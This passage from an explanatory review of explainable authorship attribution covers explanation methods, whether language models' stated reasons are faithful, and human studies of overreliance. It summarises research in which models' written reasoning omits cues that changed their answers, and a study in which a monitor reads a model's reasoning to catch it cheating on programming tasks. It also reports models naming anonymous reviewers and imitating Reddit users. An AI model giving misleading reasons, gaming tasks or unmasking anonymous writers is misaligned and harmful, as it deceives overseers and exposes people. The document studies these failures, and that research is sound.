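|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| − |*z*₁ − *z*₂|,

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the feature's scores in the two texts. The result is twice the smaller departure from the average if both texts depart in the same direction, and zero if they depart in opposite directions. For a different-author verdict, the system ranks features by |*z*₁ − *z*₂|, the size of the difference. When the network reverses a verdict, the list therefore switches from differences to similarities, and the features that had counted against the match may vanish from view. With 680 features, almost any two texts will have five in common, so an analyst should see both lists.

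A feature can also be easy to check and still reflect a text's subject. In another pair, by different authors, one passage stood out for adjectives followed by proper nouns: "vengeful Sith", "fallen Master", "former Senator" and "wounded Padawan". Anyone can confirm the count, but much of it comes from the passage's *Star Wars* subject matter.

### Describing a neural embedding afterwards

The most accurate networks need no changes if someone describes their embeddings in words. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* does this for LUAR and a version of it trained further on HIATUS data. The method averages each author's embeddings and groups authors whose averages are close together. A language model describes the style of every training document, and further processing reduces the descriptions to 1,470 short phrases. The method then assigns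 each group the phrases that are more frequent in its documents than in the whole collection. To explain a new text, the method finds the nearest groups and reports their phrases.

To test the groups, the researchers replaced each text's embedding with a list of its similarities to the groups' centres, and compared texts using those lists. The new scores correlated at 0.79 with the original model's, compared with 0.23 to 0.56 for alternatives built from existing lists of style features. But using the groups raised the equal error rate from 2 to about 6 per cent for the version with further training.

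The correlation shows that the groups preserve much of the information in the embeddings, but not that the phrases describe the groups correctly, because the test does not use the phrases. Swapping "friendly tone" and "mathematical equations" between two groups would leave the correlation at 0.79. A test that used the phrases could also succeed even if the description were wrong. If people who write about debt on the forum also tend to write formally, a description based on formality would often agree with a network that matches texts about debt. The paper acknowledges that it did not evaluate faithfulness.

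The phrases also vary when the language model describes the same texts again. In the paper, they stabilized after about 20 rounds of prompting, but the main experiments used only one to save computation.

In IXAM, the interactive map by Alshomary and colleagues, the analyst chooses the group by zooming in. The map only approximates the embeddings in two dimensions, so two writers who are neighbours on it may be further apart in the original embeddings. The explanation also depends on the area the analyst zooms in on, since a wider or narrower area contains different writers.

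The grammatical features that IXAM counts come from Gram2vec. In the tool's worked example, one feature was punctuation followed by a proper noun. One of the unknown writer's posts reads "Nexus 5, stock Nougat , Google Keyboard", so the count may partly reflect the product names.

*Scaling Up Authorship Attribution* (Striebel, Edikala and colleagues, 2024) describes a HIATUS system that ties readable features more closely to the embedding. One network learns both to recognise authors and to predict readable features, such as the kinds of situation that a text's words evoke ("suffered", for example, evokes a catastrophe). The system attributes texts with the network's embedding alone and can then predict the readable features to explain the result. Training on both tasks makes the embedding more likely to contain those features, but as with probes, the network may contain a feature without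 using it for the decision.

### Rudin's argument and the accuracy gap

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models when the stakes are high, because a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, nobody would need the original. Where the two differ, the explanation misleads users, who cannot tell where this happens. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data have meaningful features. People who understand a model can find its mistakes and improve it.

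Her first argument applies directly to descriptions added afterwards. The groups of authors only approximate the original model's scores, even before anyone describes the groups in words. The argument applies only partly to residualized similarity, because its readable score is part of the calculation, but the network that corrects that score is as opaque as any other.

Raw text does not come with meaningful features, so someone has to choose them, and the choice matters a great deal. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Gram2vec scored 0.63 on Reddit, against 0.84 for LUAR, which is a serious loss for an analyst searching thousands of accounts. LambdaG, which is also readable, can match or beat LUAR on other texts. But the studies used different collections and amounts of text, so they do not show how LambdaG would do on single Reddit comments.

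An accuracy gap is also hard to interpret when models can score well by using spurious signals. If LUAR's lead on news articles comes partly from recognising the subjects each reporter covers, a model that doesn't use this signal may be better for comparing two people who write about the same subject. Evaluators should repeat the comparison on texts about the same subject before rejecting a readable model for its lower score.

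Rudin also proposes, more modestly, that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how well interpretable ones perform. In the forum case, this would mean running LambdaG and LUAR on the same posts. Reviews in the short-review collection average about 150 tokens, so LambdaG's result there is encouraging for a 200-word threat but not for a 25-word one.

An agency might also use LUAR to search 100,000 accounts and LambdaG to examine the best matches. The examiner could then trace every LambdaG score, but LUAR's rankings would still have determined which accounts were on the shortlist. If LUAR ranks accounts that mention unpaid invoices higher, the shortlist may leave out an author who had never posted about money before.

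## Are a language model's written reasons the reasons for its answer?

Instead of using a specialised classifier, an examiner can paste the threat and the suspect's posts into a general language model and ask whether one person wrote them all, and why. The reply is in ordinary English, with quotations, so a non-expert can follow it more easily than a heat map or a list of z-scores. But the model generates its reasons in the same way as its verdict, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons describe how it reached the verdict.

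### How a model writes a verdict and its justification

A language model writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. Even then, the network may already favour one verdict before it writes the first reason. Many current models also write a long draft before they reply, and that draft may already determine the answer.

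A language model can also classify texts without writing any reasons. Mikros describes a method in which Llama3-70B estimates the probability that each of ten candidates wrote a text. The method was right about 85 per cent of the time on film reviews and blogs, but it doesn't give the analyst an explanation.

PromptAV, a method from *Who Wrote It and Why?* (Hung, Hu and colleagues, 2023), prompts a language model to give its reasons in a fixed form. The model compares two texts step by step on listed features, such as punctuation, idioms and sentence structure, and then states how confident it is that they share an author. In *CAVE*, Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to write such explanations. This model is small enough to run offline, so police could use it without sending evidence to an outside company. They produced the training explanations by prompting a language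 model rather than asking linguists to write them.

CAVE's explanations all have the same structure, so a reader can split each one into parts that cover one linguistic feature each and check whether those parts support the verdict. If five parts describe similarities, one describes a difference and the verdict is "different authors", the explanation doesn't support the verdict. Ramnath and colleagues report that the explanations scored well in human and automatic evaluations, and that accuracy was competitive on three difficult datasets.

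This check catches explanations that contradict the model's verdict, but it would miss a case where the model matched the threat to the suspect's posts because of the invoices and then wrote a coherent paragraph about punctuation. Training on explanations in a fixed form may make such cases harder to spot, because the model learns to write about the listed features regardless of what decided the verdict.

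### A prompt that demands quotations

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of written reasons in authorship work, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. They gave models a single text, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. Separate versions of the prompt asked whether a person or an AI wrote the text, which AI model wrote it, and which person wrote it.

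In all three versions, the model must list every major feature it finds. For each feature, it must give an exact quotation, the answer the feature supports, the strength of the evidence and the reason the feature supports that answer. It then weighs the evidence in prose, names the decisive factor and gives its prediction last.

General models now match specialised detectors at recognising AI-written text. Across 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. The models also judged who had supplied a text's ideas, as distinct from its wording. GPT-6.1 Sol was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a detector built for that purpose.

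For the second question, the researchers collected 2,542 texts by 34 AI models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 per cent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35 per cent of the others. It named the exact model for 11 per cent. When Fable answered "Anthropic", it was right only 51 per cent of the time, because it also attributed many texts from other companies to Anthropic.

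Results from two weaker models show that a detailed explanation can mean little. GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI or Anthropic for 93 per cent of all texts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 99 per cent. Each answer was supposed to include quotations and reasons. When Desai and colleagues pooled these reasons, they found that the supposed signs of GPT and Claude were mostly unspecific and also appeared in other companies' texts. The explanations made what was largely a fixed habit look like an analysis of the text, and someone who read only one of them could not have noticed this.

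Independent evidence supports the claim that the stronger models' answers follow writing style. The researchers compared texts by the frequencies of 150 common words and 16 features such as punctuation and sentence length. The more an AI model's texts resembled Claude's rather than GPT's on these measures, the more of them the detectors attributed to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This comparison cannot confirm that any particular feature mentioned in an explanation affected the answer.

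### Dates that were cited but seldom mattered

In 9.5 per cent of its explanations of texts written entirely by people, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed the text was older than language models. This argument is sensible, and a reader can check that the date is there. But it can mislead, because someone can have an AI reword an old text and keep the date. When Opus used the argument on texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy in identifying who wrote the prose fell from 80.3 to 35.4 per cent.

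Desai and colleagues tested whether the dates caused these errors. In a sample of 860 documents, 190 mentioned a year. They changed every year in those 190 to 2026 and ran the models again. They also ran the models twice on the unchanged texts, because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The table shows how many of the 190 verdicts changed.

| Model | Ideas: years changed | Ideas: same text rerun | Prose: years changed | Prose: same text rerun |
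|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the first three models, changing the years had no more effect than asking again. It did affect DeepSeek, and 29 of its 30 changed verdicts about ideas went from "human" to "AI", as expected if it had counted an old date as evidence of a person. An analyst can therefore take a remark about dates seriously when DeepSeek makes it, but the same remark from Opus is usually not the reason for its verdict.

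The test covers every document that contains a year, even if Opus hadn't mentioned the date, so fewer than 190 cases are relevant. The sample contains 229 texts written entirely by people, and at its usual rate Opus would have cited a date for about 22 of them. Across the whole set, the edit switched only three verdicts from "human" to "AI", two on ideas and one on prose. Even if all three were among those 22 texts, the date was unnecessary for most of the verdicts it was supposed to support.

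Opus may have used a reason even if removing it didn't change the verdict. It may have had several sufficient reasons, just as deleting "invoice" has no effect on a score if "payment" alone produces the same score. Opus could also still have inferred the edited texts' age from the events or products they mentioned. And Desai and colleagues report only verdicts, so a date could have shifted Opus's estimate without changing its verdict.

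The most likely explanation for the 35.4 per cent is that the date argument and the error had a common cause. Some of the AI-written texts in the collection were human texts that an AI had barely edited. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2 per cent of the words. Such a text reads as human, and Opus may have judged it human from its wording, then added the date as support.

### Why agreement between explanations proves little

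If two models give the same reasons for the same verdict, an analyst might take one as confirming the other. Desai and colleagues compared the explanations that Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon wrote for about 2,850 documents. Opus matched the points across explanations, and two people checked a small sample of its work. An overlap score of 1 means two explanations made exactly the same points.

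Any two of the models gave the same verdict on 96 to 98 per cent of the documents and cited much the same evidence, but they often differed on which points were decisive. Their lists of evidence overlapped by 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the pair and on whether the question concerned ideas or prose. The points they identified as decisive overlapped by only 0.54 to 0.68.

The overlap in evidence is not surprising, because the models were given the same text and the prompt told them to list every major feature. They were probably also trained on many of the same articles about the signs of AI writing. Two models could therefore give the same stereotyped reasons even if they reached their verdicts in some other way. Comparing their explanations does not test whether either one describes how the model reached its verdict. Similarly, Xie and Al-Moubayed found that three attribution methods agreed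 with one another much better than with the measured effects.

When Opus named the human author of the same text several times, the decisive factors it gave overlapped by 0.73 between runs. For Argon, the overlap was 0.79. Either the deciding factor changed between runs, or some of the explanations misstated it. In both cases, an analyst who reads only one explanation does not learn everything that can lead the model to its answer.

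### Cues that the reasoning left out

Opus cited dates that made little difference to its answer. An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by omitting a cue that changed the answer. This is more dangerous because the reader has no reason to suspect the cue. Researchers study this failure by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a biasing cue, such as a remark that the user thought a certain answer was right. When the cue pointed to wrong answers, accuracy over 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

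Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which has helped somewhat. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested cues such as a professor's opinion. When a cue changed the answer, DeepSeek R1's reasoning described its influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint, including answers hidden in a question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint 39 per cent of the time for R1 and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's two results differ by 20 points, so the rate depends a good deal on the cue and on what counts as mentioning its influence. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both date from early 2025, and newer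 models may behave differently.

An examiner could easily supply such a cue by accident. If the prompt mentions that the police suspect the subcontractor, the model may answer "same author" because of it but cite semicolon use as its reason. The examiner can test for this by running the comparison with and without that detail, and should normally leave it out.

### Evidence that written reasoning is informative

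The hints in these experiments were easy to use. A model can copy an answer from the metadata without writing out any steps, so the hint can affect its answer without appearing in its reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to decode (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). The models had to decode these hints in writing, and their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used them.

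A model's written reasoning can also be useful without being complete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95 per cent of cases when given the other model's reasoning, but 60 per cent when given only its actions.

In authorship work, asking a model for evidence can change its answers. Desai and colleagues tried prompts of increasing detail on about 5,500 documents. Adding the structured list of observations to a prompt that already defined the task raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy on who had the ideas from 92.0 to 96.6 per cent and cut its false alarms from 11.3 to 3.4 per cent. Writing the analysis therefore seems to help the model judge ideas. The same addition barely changed its accuracy in judging prose, which went from 88.8 to 88.5 per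 cent. The model may recognise AI wording without needing to list the signs.

The content of an explanation can also help predict whether the answer is right. Fable guessed who wrote each of 5,000 peer reviews, and the researchers sorted the topics in its explanations. Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned references to earlier research or technical reasoning. It was right less often when the explanation focused on the review's form and layout (correlation −0.36). An analyst can use this pattern even if the explanations are unfaithful. If the reasons would fit any forum post, the model has probably found nothing specific.

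### Naming people from a single text

Peer reviews are a demanding test because reviewers are anonymous. One of the researchers had helped run the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), so had access to 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. The other texts were also either private or too recent to be in the models' main training data. The table shows the share of texts whose author each model named correctly.

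| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 22% |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% | 9% |
| Research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% | 35% | 23% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 23% |
| Reddit comments of 200 words or more | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 5% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 13% |

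The figure in the last row is low partly because it includes reviews that Pangram labelled as AI-written, about half of the total. Among the rest, Fable named 39 per cent of the reviewers.

The models were much more likely to identify writers they were familiar with. To measure familiarity, the researchers gave the models only a name or username and asked for a rating from 0 to 3. Among the ICML reviewers, Fable named the author of 76 per cent of the reviews by people it rated 3, but of no reviews by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus named 44 per cent of the authors it rated at least 1.5 and 4 per cent of the rest. Its ratings separated the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a count of each account's recent posts. Identification also depended on how often users posted. Fable identified 69 per cent of comments by users who had posted more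 than 500 times in the same community over a year, but 2 per cent of those by users who had not posted there at all.

### Style as an explanation for recognition

The explanations for these answers usually mention both content and style. For a new story in *The New Yorker*, Fable named Joyce Carol Oates with 93 per cent confidence. Its explanation cited sentences without subjects, sentences that begin with "For" and menacing speech without quotation marks, and described the pairing of syntax and subject matter as characteristic of her. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, Fable named the right reviewer, and its explanation cited the combination of his description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, his specialist view of economic growth and happiness, and his British spelling with slightly non-native syntax.

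Forensic linguists also argue from combinations of features. Mikros recalls that twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", together linked the Unabomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski, though each was unremarkable alone. Fable gives no reference data showing how rare its combinations are. Its claim that a habit is characteristic of Oates rests on what it learned in training, which readers cannot inspect.

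An explanation based on style may therefore be true and still omit what made the answer possible. Suppose a model attributes the threat to the subcontractor's account and cites "whilst" and the semicolons. If the account has posted 600 times on a public forum, those posts were probably in the training data. The model would be much less likely to name someone with the same habits but only three posts. The explanation would make it seem that the model had compared the threat with everyone's writing, when it could realistically choose only among writers it had seen often.

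An answer can depend on both recall and style, because the model may remember a writer's style. Desai and colleagues asked Opus to imitate Reddit users, given only a username and a community, and then to name the author of each imitation. Of the 166 accounts that Opus rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, it named the imitated user at least once for 45 per cent. It did so for only 4 per cent of the familiar accounts that it had failed to identify. Opus had evidently retained something like a profile of some users. Someone who wanted to frame the subcontractor could ask for such an imitation, and an explanation based on style would then support the wrong conclusion.

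Rewriting the texts gives a rough test of how much the wording matters. The researchers had Argon disguise each author's style while keeping the content. Opus then identified who wrote about 16 per cent of the private reviews, down from 41 per cent, so wording was probably important for reviews. For research papers, the rate fell only from 35 to 31 per cent. Opus could make most of those identifications without the author's own phrasing, so an explanation that credited the phrasing would have been wrong or incomplete. A paper's subject alone often points to the people who work on it, as the earlier test with titles and abstracts showed. The subject of a review is a much weaker clue. When Opus saw only the title and abstract of the paper under review, it named the reviewer 2 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it saw the full review.

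The amount of reasoning also mattered least for the writers most familiar to the model. In a separate test on 442 Reddit comments, Fable identified 88 per cent of those by very familiar users at its lowest reasoning effort and 89 per cent at its highest. For slightly familiar users, the share rose from 8 to 38 per cent. Long reasoning seems to help the model recall less familiar writers, but it needs little reasoning to identify familiar ones. The written reasons may therefore contribute least to the most reliable answers.

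Checking the facts in an explanation doesn't show whether they were the reasons for the answer, because a model can recognise a reviewer first and then recall true facts about that person's work. The researchers extracted factual claims about the outside world, such as statements about a person's research, from four models' explanations of ICML reviews. Argon, with access to web search, found support for 95.9 per cent of the 5,414 claims it could assess. However, Argon had written some of the explanations, and the explanations averaged fewer than one such claim each.

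An examiner can at least check whether recall is likely to be involved by asking the model, in a separate session, how familiar it is with the suspect's username. A high rating means the model may have used posts outside the case file, while a low one is a reason to distrust a match by name. Fable declined to name anyone for only about 7 per cent of documents, so if the real author of the threat had never posted before, Fable would probably name somebody else and give reasons. Its stated confidence offers some protection against this. When Fable reported at least 25 per cent confidence, it was right 87 per cent of the time on the public texts, and only 0.3 per cent of all its answers were both wrong and given with at least 80 per cent confidence.

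## Do explanations help non-experts catch errors?

Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help an analyst reject a wrong match. Bao and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on authorship, with IARPA funding through HIATUS.

### Ten mystery posts

Bao and colleagues recruited 95 people online and gave each ten short "mystery posts". For each post, participants saw a writing sample from each of two people and chose which person had written the post. All three texts came from a single document, so they shared a subject and participants had to judge by style. Participants first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right for five posts and wrong for the other five, and could change their own.

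Four groups received different kinds of help at this second step. One saw only the AI's prediction. Another also saw a rationale, in which a language model described similarities and differences in style. A third saw the prediction with two rewrites of the mystery post, one in each candidate's style, on the theory that the true author's version should need fewer changes. The last group saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

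None of the explanations improved overall accuracy. Participants did modestly better than before when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. This decline was largest, and statistically significant, among people who saw both explanations, who also reported the largest drop in mental effort and time pressure. Confidence rose in all four groups, whether the AI was right or wrong, and it rose most in the two groups that saw rationales.

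In a preliminary test, the language model was less accurate when it had to explain its predictions. It was right 92 per cent of the time when asked directly, 57 per cent when it first wrote a rationale for each candidate, and 67 per cent when it also had the rewrites. An analyst who wanted only the right name might therefore have done better with the direct answer. Bao and colleagues used the less accurate procedure because the direct one gave them no reasons to show.

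### What the reliance figures count

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong. Bao and colleagues report two related measures, and higher is better for both. Relative AI reliance measures how often people correct their own mistake after the AI gives the right answer. Relative self-reliance measures how often people keep a right answer when the AI gives a wrong one. The counts in brackets are reconstructed from the published decimals.

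| What participants saw | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.108 (13 of 120) | 0.467 (56 of 120) |
| Prediction and rationale | 0.142 (17 of 120) | 0.492 (59 of 120) |
| Prediction and rewrites | 0.125 (15 of 120) | 0.542 (65 of 120) |
| Prediction and both explanations | 0.157 (18 of 115) | 0.322 (37 of 115) |

The paper defines relative AI reliance inconsistently. The text describes it as the share of answers corrected among trials where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the formula divides by all trials where the AI was right, including those where the participant had no mistake to correct. If a participant starts with two wrong answers in the five trials where the AI is right and corrects one of them, the text's definition gives 1/2 = 0.5 and the formula gives 1/5 = 0.2. The definition of relative self-reliance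 has the same problem.

The published figures appear to follow the formula, because they match the counts in brackets to three decimal places if three groups had 24 members and the last had 23, 95 in total. Many people may already have been right before they saw the AI's answer, so 0.108 does not mean that they ignored nearly nine tenths of the corrections they needed. The 0.322 means that people started and finished with the right answer in 32 per cent of the trials where the AI was wrong, not that they gave up two thirds of their right answers. Unless many people dropped a wrong answer after the AI gave the same one, their final accuracy in those trials was well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

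The paper gives no significance tests for these measures. Rewrites beat the bare prediction by nine trials in 120, which could easily be chance. A group that happened to start with more right answers would also look more resistant to bad advice under this formula. The harm from showing both explanations is better supported, because the fall in that group's accuracy was significant in a separate test.

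Fok and Weld object to grading reliance by outcomes at all. Grading this way counts accepting advice as appropriate whenever the advice turns out to be right, even if the person had no reason to expect that. They would rather grade people's strategy, which should be to rely on themselves or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the AI chose between two people and was right half the time, so anyone who could do better than guessing should have ignored it. Participants had little chance to discover this because nobody told them the right answers.

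### A 20-point gain when the model was right

*Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* reports that people matched documents by author more accurately when they had an attribution method's descriptions of each document's style. Four freelance annotators chose which of three candidate documents had the same author as a given document. Their average accuracy was 57 per cent on the 20 tasks without descriptions and 77 per cent on the 20 with them, and three of the four annotators improved. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.03 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

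These accuracy figures cover only tasks where the authorship model picked the right candidate. In the other 20 per cent, the annotators chose wrongly with or without the descriptions. If those tasks were spread evenly, including them would lower the averages to about 46 and 62 per cent. The sample is also very small. One annotator's accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.71, which matches three and then five right answers out of seven.

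The descriptions may have helped annotators by revealing the model's choice. Documents that the model places close together get similar descriptions, so an annotator who compared descriptions instead of texts would in effect follow the model. Two annotators who did this would agree more often and would be right when the model was right. The study had no group that saw only the model's prediction, so it cannot separate this effect from annotators' better understanding of style.

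The same effect could produce both studies' results. Suppose an explanation makes people follow the model more, which raises their accuracy by 20 points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 when the model is wrong. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the net gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. If it is right half the time, as in Bao and colleagues' experiment, the net gain is zero. Researchers who count only the cases where the model is right would find a gain of the full 20 points. The studies also differed in their texts, explanations and number of candidates, any of which may have affected the results.

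Three graduate students who already knew the task tried IXAM, the interactive map by Alshomary and colleagues. They judged whether a model's predictions were right, first for five predictions with the older tool's fixed descriptions and then for five with IXAM. In each set, three predictions were right and two wrong. The students strongly preferred IXAM, but they made 13 correct judgements out of 15 with either tool.

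For wrong predictions, the students' confidence averaged 4.3 out of 5 with the fixed descriptions and 3.2 with IXAM. The paper takes this as a sign that users could interpret IXAM's explanations more easily, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should make less sense. However, the students were rating confidence in their own verdicts, and the correct verdict on a wrong prediction is to reject it. One student judged all five predictions correctly with the fixed descriptions and was fully confident in rejecting the two wrong ones. With IXAM, the same student made one mistake and was less sure about the wrong predictions. That looks more like a loss than a gain, though five tasks are too few to be sure. Every student also used IXAM second, after one of its developers demonstrated it, and none worked with the prediction alone.

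### The cost of checking

People sometimes accept wrong answers even when they are given an explanation. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will trust the answer without checking.

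Five studies with 731 participants in total used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was usually 80 per cent accurate. The explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no measurable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the prediction.

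Other results fit the same account. Writing the path out as "left, up, right" made it harder to follow and did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In another study, participants relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent.

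A wrong authorship match has no flaw as easy to see as a path through a wall. The analyst in the forum case can find "whilst" in both texts within seconds, but checking whether the same person wrote both takes far longer. Suppose that check takes 40 minutes and one match in ten is wrong. Even if the check never fails, the analyst spends an average of 400 minutes per error found. An explanation that cut the check to four minutes would reduce this to 40 minutes. A longer list of shared features would not help, because it doesn't make the match quicker to test.

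Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion from earlier experiments. In eight of the 29 comparisons they list, people working with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. In three of those eight, the AI's prediction and confidence score produced the same benefit without an explanation. In the other five, which included mazes and factual questions, the explanation let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allow verification, so the pattern is less independent evidence than it appears.

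Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 136 people to judge eight AI answers to questions about short passages. Half of the answers were wrong. Depending on their group, participants saw a heat map computed from the model, words highlighted by other people, a written explanation or no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For example, people with heat maps from integrated gradients were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for people who judged the same answers without an explanation.

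Across all groups, participants recognised 515 of 544 right answers, but only 283 of 544 wrong ones. They could have caught every error by reading the passage, and Fok and Weld give factual questions about a trusted text as a case where highlighting lets people verify an answer. But the passages were no longer than 175 words, so highlighting saved little reading. This fits the idea that an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier.

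Participants took longer to use the heat maps from integrated gradients than human highlighting, and rated them less helpful. Yet those who saw the heat maps had the highest accuracy, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw human highlighting. The difference was not significant, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out modest effects. They speculate that an unconvincing heat map made people read more carefully. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse (correlation −0.38), which is unsurprising because half its answers were wrong. An agency therefore cannot use its analysts' satisfaction with an explanation as evidence that the explanation works.

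### More confidence with the same accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in professional decisions. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 people looked for risks such as card fraud and unpaid loans. They saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they represent missing information. No version reliably improved accuracy, but all eight raised the estimated odds of a reviewer reporting higher confidence. The increases ranged from 2 to 58 per cent, and three were about 50 per cent or more.

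Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although the paper presents this as a study involving professional analysts. The participants worked with tables of figures rather than texts, so the result may not carry over to authorship. It is still relevant to the tests of attribution methods described earlier, because the explanations' scores on standard automatic measures, including one that removes the most important features and records the effect, did not predict better clarity or higher confidence. Developers who have shown that an explanation is faithful therefore still need to find out whether it helps people.

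In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became more confident but no more accurate after seeing an AI's explanation. The study showed them the AI's answer first and its explanation later, to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. Average confidence was 3.66 before the answer, 3.61 after it and 3.81 after the explanation. Accuracy was 49.8 per cent after the answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, although the researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time.

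People can also become more confident without judging any better. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants classified news using a language model's predictions and explanations. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50 per cent. When the AI's prediction completely differed from the reference labels, agreement fell from 26 to 18 per cent. But explanations do not always affect confidence. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested models that base their decisions on named concepts, and found no significant difference in confidence between the forms of AI support it compared (p = 0.588).

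Research on judges mostly concerns recommendations rather than explanations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, cites a study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other studies in which judges often overrode an algorithm. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, possibly because they were better at identifying what mattered in the extra information they had about each case. An investigator may also have useful extra information, such as that the subcontractor was in hospital when the threat appeared. Bao and colleagues' participants had only the texts, so their experiment could not show whether explanations help people combine a match with other evidence.

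### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to include wrong predictions and report the results for them separately. The errors should resemble those the classifier makes in use, such as matching two people who are angry about the same unpaid bills. The error rate matters too, because suspicious people do well when half the predictions are wrong but would reject many correct matches from a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time. With separate results for right and wrong predictions, an agency can work out the effect at its own error rate.

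The test also needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. Otherwise, as in the study with four annotators, nobody can tell whether people understood the evidence or just followed the model. The ranking test that IARPA suggested for HIATUS has a related gap, because people reorder documents using only the explanations, whereas an analyst can usually read the documents too. Another useful group would see explanations written for a different pair of texts. If those explanations raised confidence as much as the real ones, their content would hardly matter.

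How an experiment presents advice can change how much people rely on it. Bao and colleagues asked participants to commit to an answer first, which shows who changed their mind. Analysts will often see the score before reading anything, and Fok and Weld cite evidence that early advice anchors people's judgement. Their experiment may therefore understate how far a wrong match would sway an analyst. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models another effect, in which judges respond more to an algorithm when they see its recommendations in a larger share of their cases. A test should therefore give advice about as often as the real system would.

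Tests should also use realistic stakes and users. If 49 cents affected how carefully people checked a maze, analysts may check more carefully when a match could lead to a search of someone's home, though time pressure and a long queue of matches could make them less careful. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their task had low stakes and that online workers may differ from the people who would use such a system. Users in the IXAM evaluation knew more about language technology than the non-expert analysts HIATUS is meant for. Jurors would need a separate test, since they would probably hear about a single match from a witness and have no chance to learn how often the system errs.

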